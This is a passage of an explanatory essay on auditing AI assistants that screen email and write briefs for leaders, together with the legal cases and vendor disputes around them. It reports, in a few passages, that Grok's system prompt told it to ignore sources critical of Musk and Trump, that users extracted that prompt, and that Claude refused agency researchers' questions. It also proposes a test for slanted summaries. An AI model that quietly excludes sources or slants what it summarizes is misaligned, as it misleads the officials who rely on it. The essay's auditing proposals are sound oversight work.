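An elusion test of the assistant's rejects also misses anything a person rejected later. Douglas Forrest, who works for a company that sells legal search services, makes this criticism in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. He cites a June 2026 paper by Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave, who examined a review in which software chose documents for a team of people to classify. A sample of the documents the software had discarded contained nothing relevant, which implied a recall of 100%. When an expert read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the team had classified it, the estimated recall was 64%. The team had rejected many of the relevant documents.

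In the same study, a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents in that collection (Cameron, *Gen AI TAR*), which is fairly encouraging.

In a minister's office, the private secretary may remove some of what the assistant surfaces. If the assistant surfaces 120 of the 156 messages that mattered and the secretary removes 15 of them, the minister sees 105, or 67%. A reviewer who sampled only the assistant's rejects would still estimate recall at 77%. The reviewer therefore needs samples from what the minister received, what her secretary removed and what the assistant rejected.

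American judges have begun to require something similar. In a 2025 case about insulin prices, a company wanted to leave documents that had gone through quality control out of its validation sample, but the judge ordered a sample from the full set, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). She also accepted the company's target of at least 70% recall as reasonable at that stage. The minister's assistant would meet that target, but the 23% of relevant messages it missed could include the one about the bearing.

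Reviewers should not know whether the assistant rejected a message, because that knowledge may make them more likely to dismiss it. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to compare software with human review that avoids this bias.

Even an unbiased reviewer can be wrong about what matters. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) used a case study of 401,960 emails to challenge the assumption that human relevance judgments are perfect. Outsiders hardly agreed with Lucca about which emails needed a reply when he tested this on his own inbox. It would be safer for the reviewer to mark everything that might have mattered and let the minister decide on those few.

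### Estimating what two readers both missed

Comparing what two readers find gives an estimate of the total that allows for both of them missing things. *Probabilities in Proofreading* (Polya, 1976) explains the method with two people looking for misprints in the same book.

Suppose the assistant again surfaces 120 messages that mattered. A person who reads all 4,000 without seeing its choices finds 100, and 80 of these are also among the assistant's 120. She has therefore found two-thirds of what the assistant found. If she also found two-thirds of everything that mattered, the total is

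120 × 100 / 80 = 150.

Together they found 120 + 100 − 80 = 140 messages, so both missed about ten.

The comparison can also correct the elusion test. If the reviewer notices only two-thirds of what matters, her sample probably contained four or five important messages rather than the three she found. The estimate of missed messages for the month would then rise to about 54, and recall would fall from 77% to 69%.

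Polya's "essential assumption" is that the two readers' chances of noticing a misprint are independent. Suppose 30 more messages mattered, but each was a PDF with a dull covering line, and both readers ignored them all. The counts of 120, 100 and 80 would not change, so the estimate would still be ten missed messages when the true number was 40. *Hazards of Optimal Proofreading* calculates what can happen if some errors are harder to spot than others. In one plausible case, where readers catch 90% of errors on average, treating all errors as equally easy to spot underestimates the number remaining by a factor of 22.

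Two assistants built on the same model would be a poor pair of readers because they would probably miss many of the same items. For mail about bridges, an engineer would be a better second reader. The two readers also need to find a reasonably large number of items in common. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* points out that the formula gives no answer when they find none in common.

### Planted warnings

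Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a false image of a gun or a bomb to the picture of an ordinary bag and record whether the screener notices it. An office could test an assistant the same way, by sending it realistic warnings based on past ones, with the names changed. If the assistant surfaces 15 out of 20, its estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%.

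These tests can cover warnings that are too rare for a random sample, and nobody has to read the minister's real mail. To test briefings, someone could add an alarming test result to a copy of the bridge folder and check whether it appears in the brief.

Someone could mistake a test message for a real warning and, for example, close a bridge because of a fictional crack. A person outside the office therefore has to keep a list of the test messages, record how the assistant ranked each one, and remove them before the minister reads them. The results can also mislead, since an assistant may rank a message low only because the test account is unfamiliar. An assistant that learns from the user's behavior may learn from the tests. Using a copy of the inbox would avoid contaminating the real one, but the copy might lack years of correspondence that affect the ranking. The tests cover only the kinds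 of warnings the office thinks to include.

### A way around the assistant

President Obama read ten letters from the public each day. His correspondence staff chose them, but the letters did not have to pass through the departments and advisers who prepared his other papers.

A minister could instead read ten random messages a day from those the assistant rejected. In a month of 21 working days, she would read 210 and find about two that mattered. If the rejected messages that month included two critical ones, she would have an 11% chance of seeing at least one of them. With so few useful finds, she would probably lose interest by the second month.

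The minister would make better use of her time by letting a few people, such as the engineer who has to approve the bridge, reach her through a phone number or address that no assistant screens. The engineer could then tell her about an objection that the meeting summary had left out. If hundreds of people had these contact details, she would soon need an assistant to sort those messages too.

A channel is of little use if people are afraid to use it. NASA had an anonymous reporting system before the Columbia accident, but people still struggled to get dissenting opinions up the hierarchy. The minister could make speaking up easier by asking the engineer, before each safety decision, whether she has any doubts that the brief omits.

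### Logs, and tracing a failure back

A log of messages the assistant did not show the leader could record each message's date, sender and priority, the model version, and the rule or reason for the ranking. For a brief, it could list the passages the software retrieved and the ones it passed over. The log needs only a reference to each original, not a copy of its text.

The log makes the other checks easier. A reviewer can draw her sample from it and see whether the number of complaints reaching the leader suddenly falls after someone adds a rule. But the office might have to ask its vendor for such a log or build one, since Outlook, for example, stores reasons only for high-priority mail.

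After a failure, a reviewer can use the log to find the earliest warning and trace it toward the leader. Suppose the bearing fails in January, and the earliest warning was the engineer's request for a third test, recorded in the meeting transcript. The summary omitted the request because the template had no heading for objections, and the assistant wrote the brief from the summary. The office would need to add that heading, since a better email ranking would have made no difference.

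Hindsight can make such a warning look more obvious than it was, so the reviewer should also look up other objections from the same period that came to nothing. If engineers raised a hundred similar doubts and 99 proved harmless, surfacing all of them would take significant time and attention, though it may still be worthwhile. The office can also learn from smaller surprises if someone spends an hour investigating whenever the minister asks why nobody told her something.

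Sampling the source material can't reveal information that never entered it. Forrest suggests using AI to look for missing documents that other documents mention, in phrases such as "see attached" or "per my earlier memo". He is writing about lawsuits, but the same search of the bridge folder might reveal that the contractor never sent its certificate.

The costs in this table are rough guesses for an office that receives 4,000 messages a month, allowing 30 seconds to read each one.

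| Method | Cost | What it detects | Who should run it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elusion sample of 300 | Two and a half hours a month | Roughly how many messages that mattered went unsurfaced | Someone outside the leader's office; the leader settles doubtful cases | Critical messages that are very rare; a reviewer who doesn't recognize them |
| Two readers | About eight hours for one week's mail | Roughly how many messages both readers missed | An expert who has not seen the assistant's choices | Shared blind spots |
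| Planted messages | A day or two to write 20, plus supervision | Whether familiar kinds of warning get through | Someone outside the office | Unrealistic messages; advance notice to whoever configures the assistant |
| Direct channel | A few minutes a week | Warnings whose senders know they are important | The leader | Fear, overuse, or staff who start screening it |
| Log of unsurfaced items | Some setup work, then storage | Sudden changes, and the reason for a particular miss | IT staff keep it; an auditor reads it | Early deletion; a vendor that records no reasons |
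| Tracing a failure back | An hour for a surprise, weeks for a disaster | The step at which a warning disappeared | Someone who did not handle the warning | Missing records; hindsight |

An office with little time should probably start with the direct channel and the monthly sample. It could save planted messages for when the vendor changes the model.

### Reading other people's mail

In the minister's sample, 297 of the 300 messages did not matter. Some may contain medical details, complaints about colleagues or legal advice, and the senders did not expect an auditor to read them.

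The private secretary can already read most of this mail, so he would be the least intrusive reviewer, but he may also have written some of the assistant's rules. As one compromise, an outsider could draw the sample and the secretary could set aside anything too sensitive for her to read. Because he could also set aside messages that are merely embarrassing, the office would have to count the messages he withholds and have a third person with the right clearance read them. The outsider can then report the totals and delete her copies.

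Collecting less mail can also improve the test. In the neck-fan case, the court had ordered a review of about four years of email, but the company exported two people's entire mailboxes, more than 650,000 messages. Favro thought so much irrelevant mail made the sample less likely to include the messages that mattered.

### An auditor who answers to the chief of staff

Suppose the chief of staff who told the assistant to "leave out routine complaints" also reviews the sample. He finds the haulier's email about jolting lorries, again decides it is routine, and reports an elusion rate of zero. He may be honest in this. If he gives the job to a junior colleague instead, she has to decide whether to tell her boss that his rule hid a safety warning.

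In litigation, too, the side that did the search usually tests it, but its opponent can see the results and ask for more, and a judge can order it. The company in the neck-fan case didn't think the search that found 28 relevant documents was necessary, and ran it only because the other side had asked. A leader's office has no opponent or judge who can demand further checks.

A company could assign this check to its internal auditors, if they report to a committee of the board as well as to the chief executive. A ministry's internal auditors work outside the minister's private office but within the department, which may not want the minister to see certain papers. Auditors from elsewhere in government would have less reason to protect the department but would know less about its subject, such as bridges, so they might need an engineer to help them judge the messages. The vendor could supply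 the logs but should not evaluate its own product.

The auditor should choose the random sample herself and agree with the leader beforehand on what makes a message important. She should send the results straight to the leader, with the missed messages attached, before the chief of staff can summarize them.

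## Who answers for what a leader was not shown?

If the transport minister lets the bridge reopen without learning that an engineer wanted a third test, a court might cancel her approval, Parliament might demand an explanation, and her department might blame the official who sent the brief. No court seems to have ruled on a leader who relied on a language model's summary. Courts have ruled on cases where officials left something out of a summary and where directors overlooked what was in their papers, but whether those rulings apply to software is still open to argument.

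### A correction the minister never saw

In the 1980s, Australia's minister for Aboriginal affairs had to decide whether to grant land in the Alligator Rivers region of the Northern Territory to its traditional owners. A land commissioner had recommended the grant after an inquiry. Peko-Wallsend, a mining company with an interest in uranium there, had not told the inquiry exactly where its deposit was, so the commissioner's report understated what the company stood to lose. The company later wrote to the government to correct this. Officials left the correction out of their summary for the minister, who approved the grant.

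The High Court ruled against the minister in 1986. The statute required him to consider how the grant would harm others, and the court held that he had to use the latest information available. In a passage quoted in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*, the court accepted that a minister "cannot be expected to read for himself all the relevant papers" and may rely on a summary. Officials can leave out insignificant facts, but if they leave out a material fact that the minister is legally bound to consider, he has not considered it, and his decision is invalid.

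The correction had reached the minister's department but not the minister, and this did not help his case. A case note, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd*, lists his "constructive knowledge" among the issues, meaning what the law treats him as knowing because his department knows it. The company did not have to prove that the officials were careless or dishonest.

The result would probably have been the same if a model had written the summary, because the ruling depends on what the minister failed to consider, not on who caused the failure. Suppose the law requires the transport minister to consider safety, and her department has an appendix showing that engineers tested the bearing only at 3°C. If her brief omits that fact, someone could challenge her approval whether her private secretary cut the appendix or the software never retrieved it.

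### When officials know something and ministers don't

In a 2005 English case about a ban on kava-kava, a herbal product, health food traders argued that ministers had made the regulations without knowing something their officials knew. In English law, a civil servant's act can count as the minister's own. The Department of Health wanted the officials' knowledge to count in the same way, but according to Casemine's summary, the Court of Appeal refused to treat ministers as knowing what only their officials knew.

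This seems to contradict the Australian ruling, but the result is much the same. In Australia, the correction was available to the minister because the department knew of it, and the minister should have considered it. The English government tried to use its officials' knowledge to show that ministers had considered enough. In neither country can a minister satisfy a duty to consider something by employing people who know about it.

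A model would be an even weaker substitute. If the bearing appendix was in the prompt but not in the brief, the department could hardly claim that the minister had considered it just because her software had processed it.

In *National Association of Health Stores and Another*, the traders still lost because the law did not oblige the ministers to consider what they had not been told. A missing fact can matter a great deal to a decision without making it unlawful, and many statutes leave ministers free to choose most of what they take into account. The transport minister might wish she had known about an angry letter from a haulier, but a court would probably not cancel her decision over it.

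Proving an omission may also be difficult. According to Casemine's summary, the department resisted disclosing the full ministerial briefing and relied on officials' summaries of it, so the judges were also asked to work from a summary. Someone challenging an AI-written brief would want the brief, the source folder, and a record of what the software retrieved.

### Is it unlawful to summarize an asylum interview?

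The most detailed legal argument about AI summaries in government concerns the Home Office's two asylum tools. Barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson make it in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), an opinion written for the campaign group Open Rights Group. They wrote it in March, before the interview summaries went into full use, and no court has endorsed it.

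The barristers start from the rule that whoever decides an asylum claim must consider all the material facts. They argue that the tools do more than index or organize the evidence because they "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider", and may filter out something crucial in the process. They conclude that aspects of the tools' use are likely to be unlawful, including the failure to tell applicants that the tools are used, according to *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful*, an announcement from Cloisters, Allen and Masters' chambers.

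The Home Office says the tool only aids caseworkers, who must still read all the evidence. Under the reasoning in the Australian case, this is a good answer if caseworkers actually do so. If a caseworker relies on the summary instead, an omission could undermine the decision. The legality of a decision may therefore depend on how much of the transcript the caseworker read, which the Home Office's pilot did not measure.

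The point about new text is weaker by itself, because a human clerk's summary is also new text and courts have long allowed decision-makers to use those. The barristers' complaint about secrecy seems stronger. According to Open Rights Group, applicants cannot see or correct the summaries of their own interviews. An applicant who told the interviewer that police had visited her sister would notice at once if the summary left out the visit, but she can't point this out if she doesn't know the summary exists.

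The barristers also rely on the government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025. It is guidance, not legislation, but they argue that it is relevant to how courts apply existing law. According to the campaign group, the Home Office confirmed in reply to a parliamentary question tabled in April 2026 that it had not followed the Playbook's principles, and mentioned the pilots in its explanation. The pilots took place before the Playbook was published, but the full rollouts came afterwards, in July 2025 and April 2026, so the timing of the pilots doesn't explain why the rollouts didn't follow the principles.

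The Electronic Immigration Network (EIN) reports that the barristers also see possible breaches of data protection and equality law, and that applicants could use the opinion to challenge decisions. A successful challenge would do more to settle these legal questions than the opinion can.

### Directors who said the debt was lost in their papers

Company directors can be personally liable for what they overlook. In the Federal Court of Australia case *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), the regulator sued eight directors and executives of Centro, which owned shopping centers. Centro's 2007 accounts classified about $1.5 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year, and failed to disclose guarantees worth about US$1.75 billion, according to the law firm Cooper Grace Ward.

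The directors said that information about the borrowings had been "lost" in a very large set of board papers. Justice Middleton did not accept this. "A board can control the information it receives," he said, as quoted in Clayton Utz's *What does the Centro case mean for directors?*. If there was too much to read, the board could have prevented that or taken more time. They could rely on other people for some things, but they still had to read and understand the accounts themselves. Halseys' *Directors' duties* explains that the directors had breached their duty of care and their duty to take reasonable steps over financial reporting.

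The penalties were mild. The court fined the chief executive A$30,000 and banned the chief financial officer from managing companies for two years. It formally declared that the non-executive directors had broken the law but did not penalize them further.

An AI summary would probably not have helped Centro's directors. A faithful summary of the accounts would have repeated the incorrect debt figure. To catch the error, a director had to compare the figure with what she already knew about the company's loans, and a director who reads only the summary has less to compare. A judge who rejected the length of the papers as an excuse is also unlikely to accept that a director relied on software to shorten them.

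Justice Middleton accepted that length might excuse a director for not properly reading less significant documents. A director therefore takes much less legal risk by having a model summarize a 90-page marketing report than by having it summarize the accounts.

Statutes that protect directors who rely on others may not help either. Australia's Corporations Act presumes that a director's reliance on information is reasonable if it came from certain people, such as a competent employee, a professional adviser or another director, and she assessed it independently. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Neither list mentions software. If a company secretary checks and signs an AI-drafted summary, both statutes probably cover it, because the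 director is then relying on the secretary. A director who uploads the papers to a chatbot at home would have a harder time claiming protection, though no court seems to have ruled on this.

### The duty to arrange for bad news

Delaware directors also have a duty of oversight, set out in the 1996 *Caremark* case. They must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings important problems to the board, and must not knowingly ignore what they learn from it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder of an ice cream company sued its directors after contaminated products killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received alarming test results that never reached the board, and the board had no committee or regular process for food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed.

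An assistant that prepares board papers is part of such a system. If a template for monthly reports has no place for safety, and no director ever asks about it, the board may end up in a similar position even if its papers are better organized. But the duty is hard to breach, because a shareholder has to show bad faith. A board that set up a reasonable system and checked it now and then would probably not be liable because the assistant missed one warning. A record of the sampling and planted warnings described earlier would be useful evidence that the directors had tried.

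### Could it be negligent not to use one?

In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges up the American east coast sailed into a gale, and the barges sank. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand still held these owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

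The same argument could apply to a director who refuses to use an AI assistant. If page 412 of the board papers shows that the company is about to breach the terms of a loan, and a two-minute search would have found it, she may struggle to explain why she didn't search. Healey gives the argument some support, since the board is responsible for making its papers manageable. The argument gets stronger as more directors use these tools, though nobody has a reliable figure for how many do.

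The comparison with radio is weaker because a receiver cost little and its owner could easily tell whether it worked, while no one has published how often an assistant misses what matters in board papers. Directors also have older remedies, such as demanding shorter papers or more time. Uploading confidential papers to an unapproved tool could be a breach. For now, a director who reads everything and uses no AI is probably safe, and one who neither reads the papers nor uses anything to search them is in the worst position. The best use of an assistant may be to ask it questions about the papers after reading them, such as "Which debts fall due within twelve months?"

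### President Trump's reported conversation with Grok

A dispute over White House records shows how hard it can be to establish what software a leader consulted. In October 2026 TIME reported that Donald Trump had spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, during a meeting with Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) attributes the account to an official who was present. Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. American forces captured Maduro a few weeks after the meeting.

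The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* points out that no evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation. The United States was already blockading Venezuela when the meeting took place, so Trump had plainly been considering action against Maduro without Grok's help.

On October 28, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump about the report (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They begin by asking whether Trump had sought Grok's advice, but by the second page they treat this as fact ("you consulted Grok—but not Congress"). They also mention an intelligence report that wrongly described a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for nuclear weapons because its author had relied on a chatbot. Officials discovered the mistake as the military was preparing to intercept the ship.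 An omission from Grok's answers about Venezuela would have been harder to notice than this mistake.

Raskin and Garcia argue that the Presidential Records Act of 1978 obliges the White House to keep official prompts and the chatbots' answers. The act covers material that the president or his staff create or receive in the course of official duties, which seems broad enough to include both. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* reports that they also want to know whether vendors can read the prompts and whether the White House logs its staff's use of chatbots. They asked for a description of Trump's own use, including any with outsiders such as Musk present, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026). If a visitor types the questions into his own phone, the only copy may be in the visitor's account.

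A White House official told Politico, "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law," as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*. The meaning of that statement depends on which records the White House thinks the law requires. In April the Justice Department had issued an opinion that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional and "invalid in its entirety", a phrase Schiff (2026) and fellow senators quoted in a protest letter. In May a federal court ordered the White House Office, the National Security Council and the president's advisers to comply with the act in full, according to DRG News (2026). The December meeting took place before both the opinion and the order.

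Raskin and Garcia were in the minority when they wrote, so the White House could ignore them. Democrats have since won both chambers and will gain subpoena power on January 3, 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). A subpoena can produce a transcript of the conversation only if somebody saved one.

National Archives guidance calls for federal agencies to keep a record of AI use and its results if they rely on them to make decisions or conduct official business, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. But each agency decides whether an official's use is a personal convenience or a record. An official who asks a chatbot to shorten a report before writing her own advice could in good faith classify that use either way.

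### Would a record of prompts and answers be enough?

Suppose the transport minister's office keeps every prompt and every brief. After the bearing fails, an investigator finds the prompt "Summarize this folder in two pages" and the two pages that resulted. Neither shows her that an appendix was missing. What she can learn depends on what else the office kept:

| What the office kept | What the investigator can establish | What she still can't |
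|---|---|---|
| The prompt and the brief | What the private secretary asked for and the minister received | Whether the folder contained anything about the tests |
| The folder as well | That the brief omitted the appendix | Whether the model ever received the appendix |
| The list of retrieved passages as well | Whether the loss came at retrieval or at compression | Whether somebody told the minister about it in person |

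Most offices keep the documents anyway, so an investigator with time to compare 300 pages with two can usually recover the information in the second row. Email is harder because nobody types a prompt for each message that an assistant ranks. A rule requiring the office to keep prompts and answers might not cover a message that the assistant left unmarked. For email, a log of the items the assistant did not surface would be the main evidence of what the software did.

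The office also has to keep these records long enough. In England, people generally have up to three months to ask a court to review a minister's decision, but Redbox deleted its chats after 30 days. The Australian regulator sued Centro's directors in 2009 over accounts from 2007, by which time an audit log kept for 180 days would already have been deleted.

A lawyer might nevertheless advise the office not to keep a list of what the assistant left out. The list would show which warnings the department had and did not pass on, and someone challenging the minister's decision would need to prove that. But even without the list, the engineer's appendix would still be in the folder, where the other side could find it, and the minister might first hear of it in court.

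## Does this shift power to assistants and their vendors?

Attention-gating power is the ability to influence decisions by controlling what reaches the people who make them. Suppose the transport minister approves reopening the bridge without learning that an engineer wanted a third test. She made the decision, but whoever or whatever removed the engineer's request from her papers had some influence over it.

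The argument that AI assistants transfer this power to their vendors has three steps. First, an issue a minister never hears about cannot get onto her agenda. Second, whoever selects what she reads therefore influences her decisions without making them. Third, a few companies supply the models that do the selecting. Research in political science and economics that predates language models supports the first two steps, and the evidence about vendors comes from governments' dealings with them. None of this evidence includes measurements from leaders' own offices.

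### Issues that never reach the agenda

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized fellow political scientists who measured power by who won open disagreements. A group can also have power because nobody raises the disagreement. Bachrach and Baratz describe a professor who decides to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects to be alone. Anyone who studied only the votes at that meeting would conclude that the policy had no opponents.

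The minister's meeting about the bridge might look just as harmonious. Bachrach and Baratz would ask why nobody mentioned a third test. They also counted barriers that people create unknowingly as a form of power. By their account, an official who wrote a template with no heading for objections had some power over the decision about the bridge, even if he had never thought about its bearings.

Critics of this idea have long complained that an issue that never came up is hard to study. An assistant makes it a little easier, because the engineer's memo is still in the folder and anyone can compare it with the brief.

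But most issues can reach a minister in several ways. Journalists write about them, members of parliament ask questions, and hauliers ring up. An assistant that leaves out a row already in the newspapers has little influence over whether the minister hears of it. The first step of the argument is strongest for early warnings that only one or two people have given.

### Following advice that you can't check

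In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose a project. Some projects would be disastrous, so a boss who knows nothing about them won't pick one at random. If she has learned enough to judge, she picks her own favorite. If only the subordinate knows enough, she approves his recommendation.

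Let E be the chance that the boss knows enough and e the chance that the subordinate does. She always has formal authority, but he has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. If her favorite project is worth 1 to her and his favorite is worth α to her on average, she can expect, before counting the cost of finding out,

E + (1 − E) × e × α.

Suppose the minister used to understand 20% of her decisions well enough to judge them herself, while her office understood 60%. With an assistant, she reads less and understands 10%, but her office understands 90%. Let α be 0.9 throughout.

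| | Before the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| She judges for herself | 20% | 10% |
| She follows a recommendation | 48% | 81% |
| Nobody knows enough to decide | 32% | 9% |
| Average value to her | 0.63 | 0.83 |

In this invented example, a leader can lose control and still be better off, which may be why she accepts the change. She would be worse off than before only if the assistant also lowered α below about 0.66, for example by recommending what suited somebody else. Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency both increase a subordinate's real authority, and ministers face a great deal of both.

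Their subordinate wants a particular project, though. An assistant that drops facts at random would make the minister's decisions worse without favoring any particular outcome. The loss gives somebody power only if that person can choose, or at least predict, which facts will disappear.

### Vendors, staff and the model's habits

A vendor can affect more leaders than anyone else involved, but it usually knows less about each of them. OpenAI, for example, has little reason to know or care that a British minister is deciding about a bearing this morning. It could make everybody's summaries shorter or more cautious, but it would struggle to keep one test result out of that minister's summary. The exception is a subject in which the vendor has an obvious interest, such as AI regulation or its own contract.

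The staff who configure the assistant can target specific decisions much more precisely than its vendor can. A chief of staff knows what the minister will decide at ten, who objects and how they tend to word their emails. He could hide a letter without the assistant, but with it he can write one rule that hides every similar letter for a year. In this case the assistant increases the power of a human gatekeeper.

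The model's tendencies may have the largest everyday effect, because they apply whenever nobody has given a more specific instruction. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* warns that a model drafting a submission may implicitly favor some political principles over others. An official who doesn't notice could send the minister a recommendation that conflicts with the minister's views. The institute also says models tend to give standard answers and miss recent or unwritten knowledge. All of this can happen without anyone intending it, so the minister can lose influence even if nobody else gains control.

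For a single decision like the one about the bridge, the staff probably have the most usable power. Vendors matter more when the same model serves many offices.

### How much does Britain depend on three companies?

The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (June 2025) reported which models four of the British government's Humphrey tools used. Consult (which analyzes responses to public consultations), Lex and Parlex all used OpenAI's GPT. Redbox used GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Three companies therefore supplied the models, and OpenAI supplied models for all four tools.

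Ed Newton-Rex, who obtained this list through a freedom of information request, runs Fairly Trained and campaigns against companies training AI on creative work without permission. He argued that the government can't regulate these companies effectively while building their models into its own operations so quickly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied that the NHS both buys medicines and regulates them.

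A drug company doesn't normally summarize the evidence for its own regulator, but an AI vendor's model could end up doing so. If a department used Consult on responses to a consultation about AI and copyright, an OpenAI model would be condensing complaints about OpenAI. The summary might be fair, but the department would be wise to also use another company's model and have people read a sample of the responses.

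The government is less tied to these companies than the list suggests. The Guardian reported that the government had no overarching commercial agreement with them. It paid for what it used through existing cloud contracts and could swap models as better ones appeared. The amounts were also very small, with notes of a one-hour meeting costing less than 50p. Switching costs are more likely to come from testing the new model and retraining staff than from the contract.

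Companies that develop their own models can also depend on other vendors. Meta develops language models, but its employees' Second Brain tool is built on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s CEO is developing a personal AI assistant to handle executive duties* (2026).

### The order to stop using Claude

A 2026 dispute in the United States showed that a government and a vendor can each disrupt the other. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic said Claude could not yet be used safely for either purpose, and the Pentagon said that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

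On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, removed the company from its main purchasing schedule and from USAi.gov, a platform where agencies try out AI models. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and canceled its contracts. But it required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so even a customer determined to leave evidently could not switch immediately.

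By late March, Anthropic knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or stopped using its technology, and ten more that had contracts or used it through other companies. FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation* takes these figures from a company executive's declaration. On March 26, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the ban on Anthropic. GSA then restored the company to its previous status and said it would offer Anthropic's models in GSA's own chat tool.

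An official at a civilian agency who used Claude to summarize her papers could therefore have lost access to it in February and regained access in April. The dispute had nothing to do with how well it summarized. If she switched to another model in between, her briefs may also have included and omitted different things.

Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold the designation under the other law. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label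 Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

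### Have vendors slanted what leaders read?

The two courts disagreed partly over whether a vendor is a risk simply because it can influence its model. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. She saw no articulable reason to believe the company would sabotage its model, and considered its technology no riskier than any other "black box" model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

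The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after deployment. But the appeals court found it enough to uphold the supply chain risk designation that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under this law.

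The government had a strong incentive to show that Anthropic had misused its influence. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. Neither example involved a slanted summary. A refusal can be dangerous during a military operation, but the user knows about it, whereas an official whose brief omits something isn't alerted to the omission.

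The clearest example of a slanted instruction comes from a public chatbot, xAI's Grok. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. The incident shows how easily someone at a vendor can exclude unwelcome sources, but not that any vendor has slanted a minister's brief. Users caught the instruction quickly because they could get Grok to reveal its prompt.

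Weaker signs are hard to interpret. When The Guardian asked ChatGPT which models Humphrey used and whether OpenAI was involved, it said the information was not available. The answer may have been evasive, or ChatGPT may not have had the information, which the government had only just released.

A department could test for slant by taking 50 reports that criticize a technology company and making two versions of each, identical except that one names OpenAI and the other names Google. After GPT summarized all 100, the department would count the criticisms left in the summaries. If GPT kept 80% of the criticisms of Google but only 60% of the same criticisms of OpenAI, the department would have good evidence of slant, whatever the cause. It should repeat the test with Gemini, because a model might treat the two companies differently for reasons unrelated to who built it.

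### Ten departments and one warning

Concentration among vendors could do harm even if every vendor is neutral. Suppose ten departments receive the same warning, and each department's assistant has a 10% chance of leaving it out of the brief. If the omissions are independent, the chance that all ten departments miss the warning is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use identical tools that always treat the same text the same way, that chance is one in ten.

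On average, one department misses the warning in either case, but with identical tools, all the departments miss it together or none do. The chance that at least one department misses it is 10% with identical tools and 65% with independent ones (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Identical tools are therefore better if every department must act on its own copy, for example to replace a faulty part. But if one alert official can phone the other nine departments, independent tools are much safer.

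Real assistants fall between these extremes, but even a small shared weakness makes it much more likely that every department misses the same warning. Suppose the model's tendency to treat two-line warnings as minor makes all ten departments miss the same 1% of warnings, and their other omissions are independent. The chance that all ten miss a given warning is then about 1%, a hundred million times the chance with fully independent tools.

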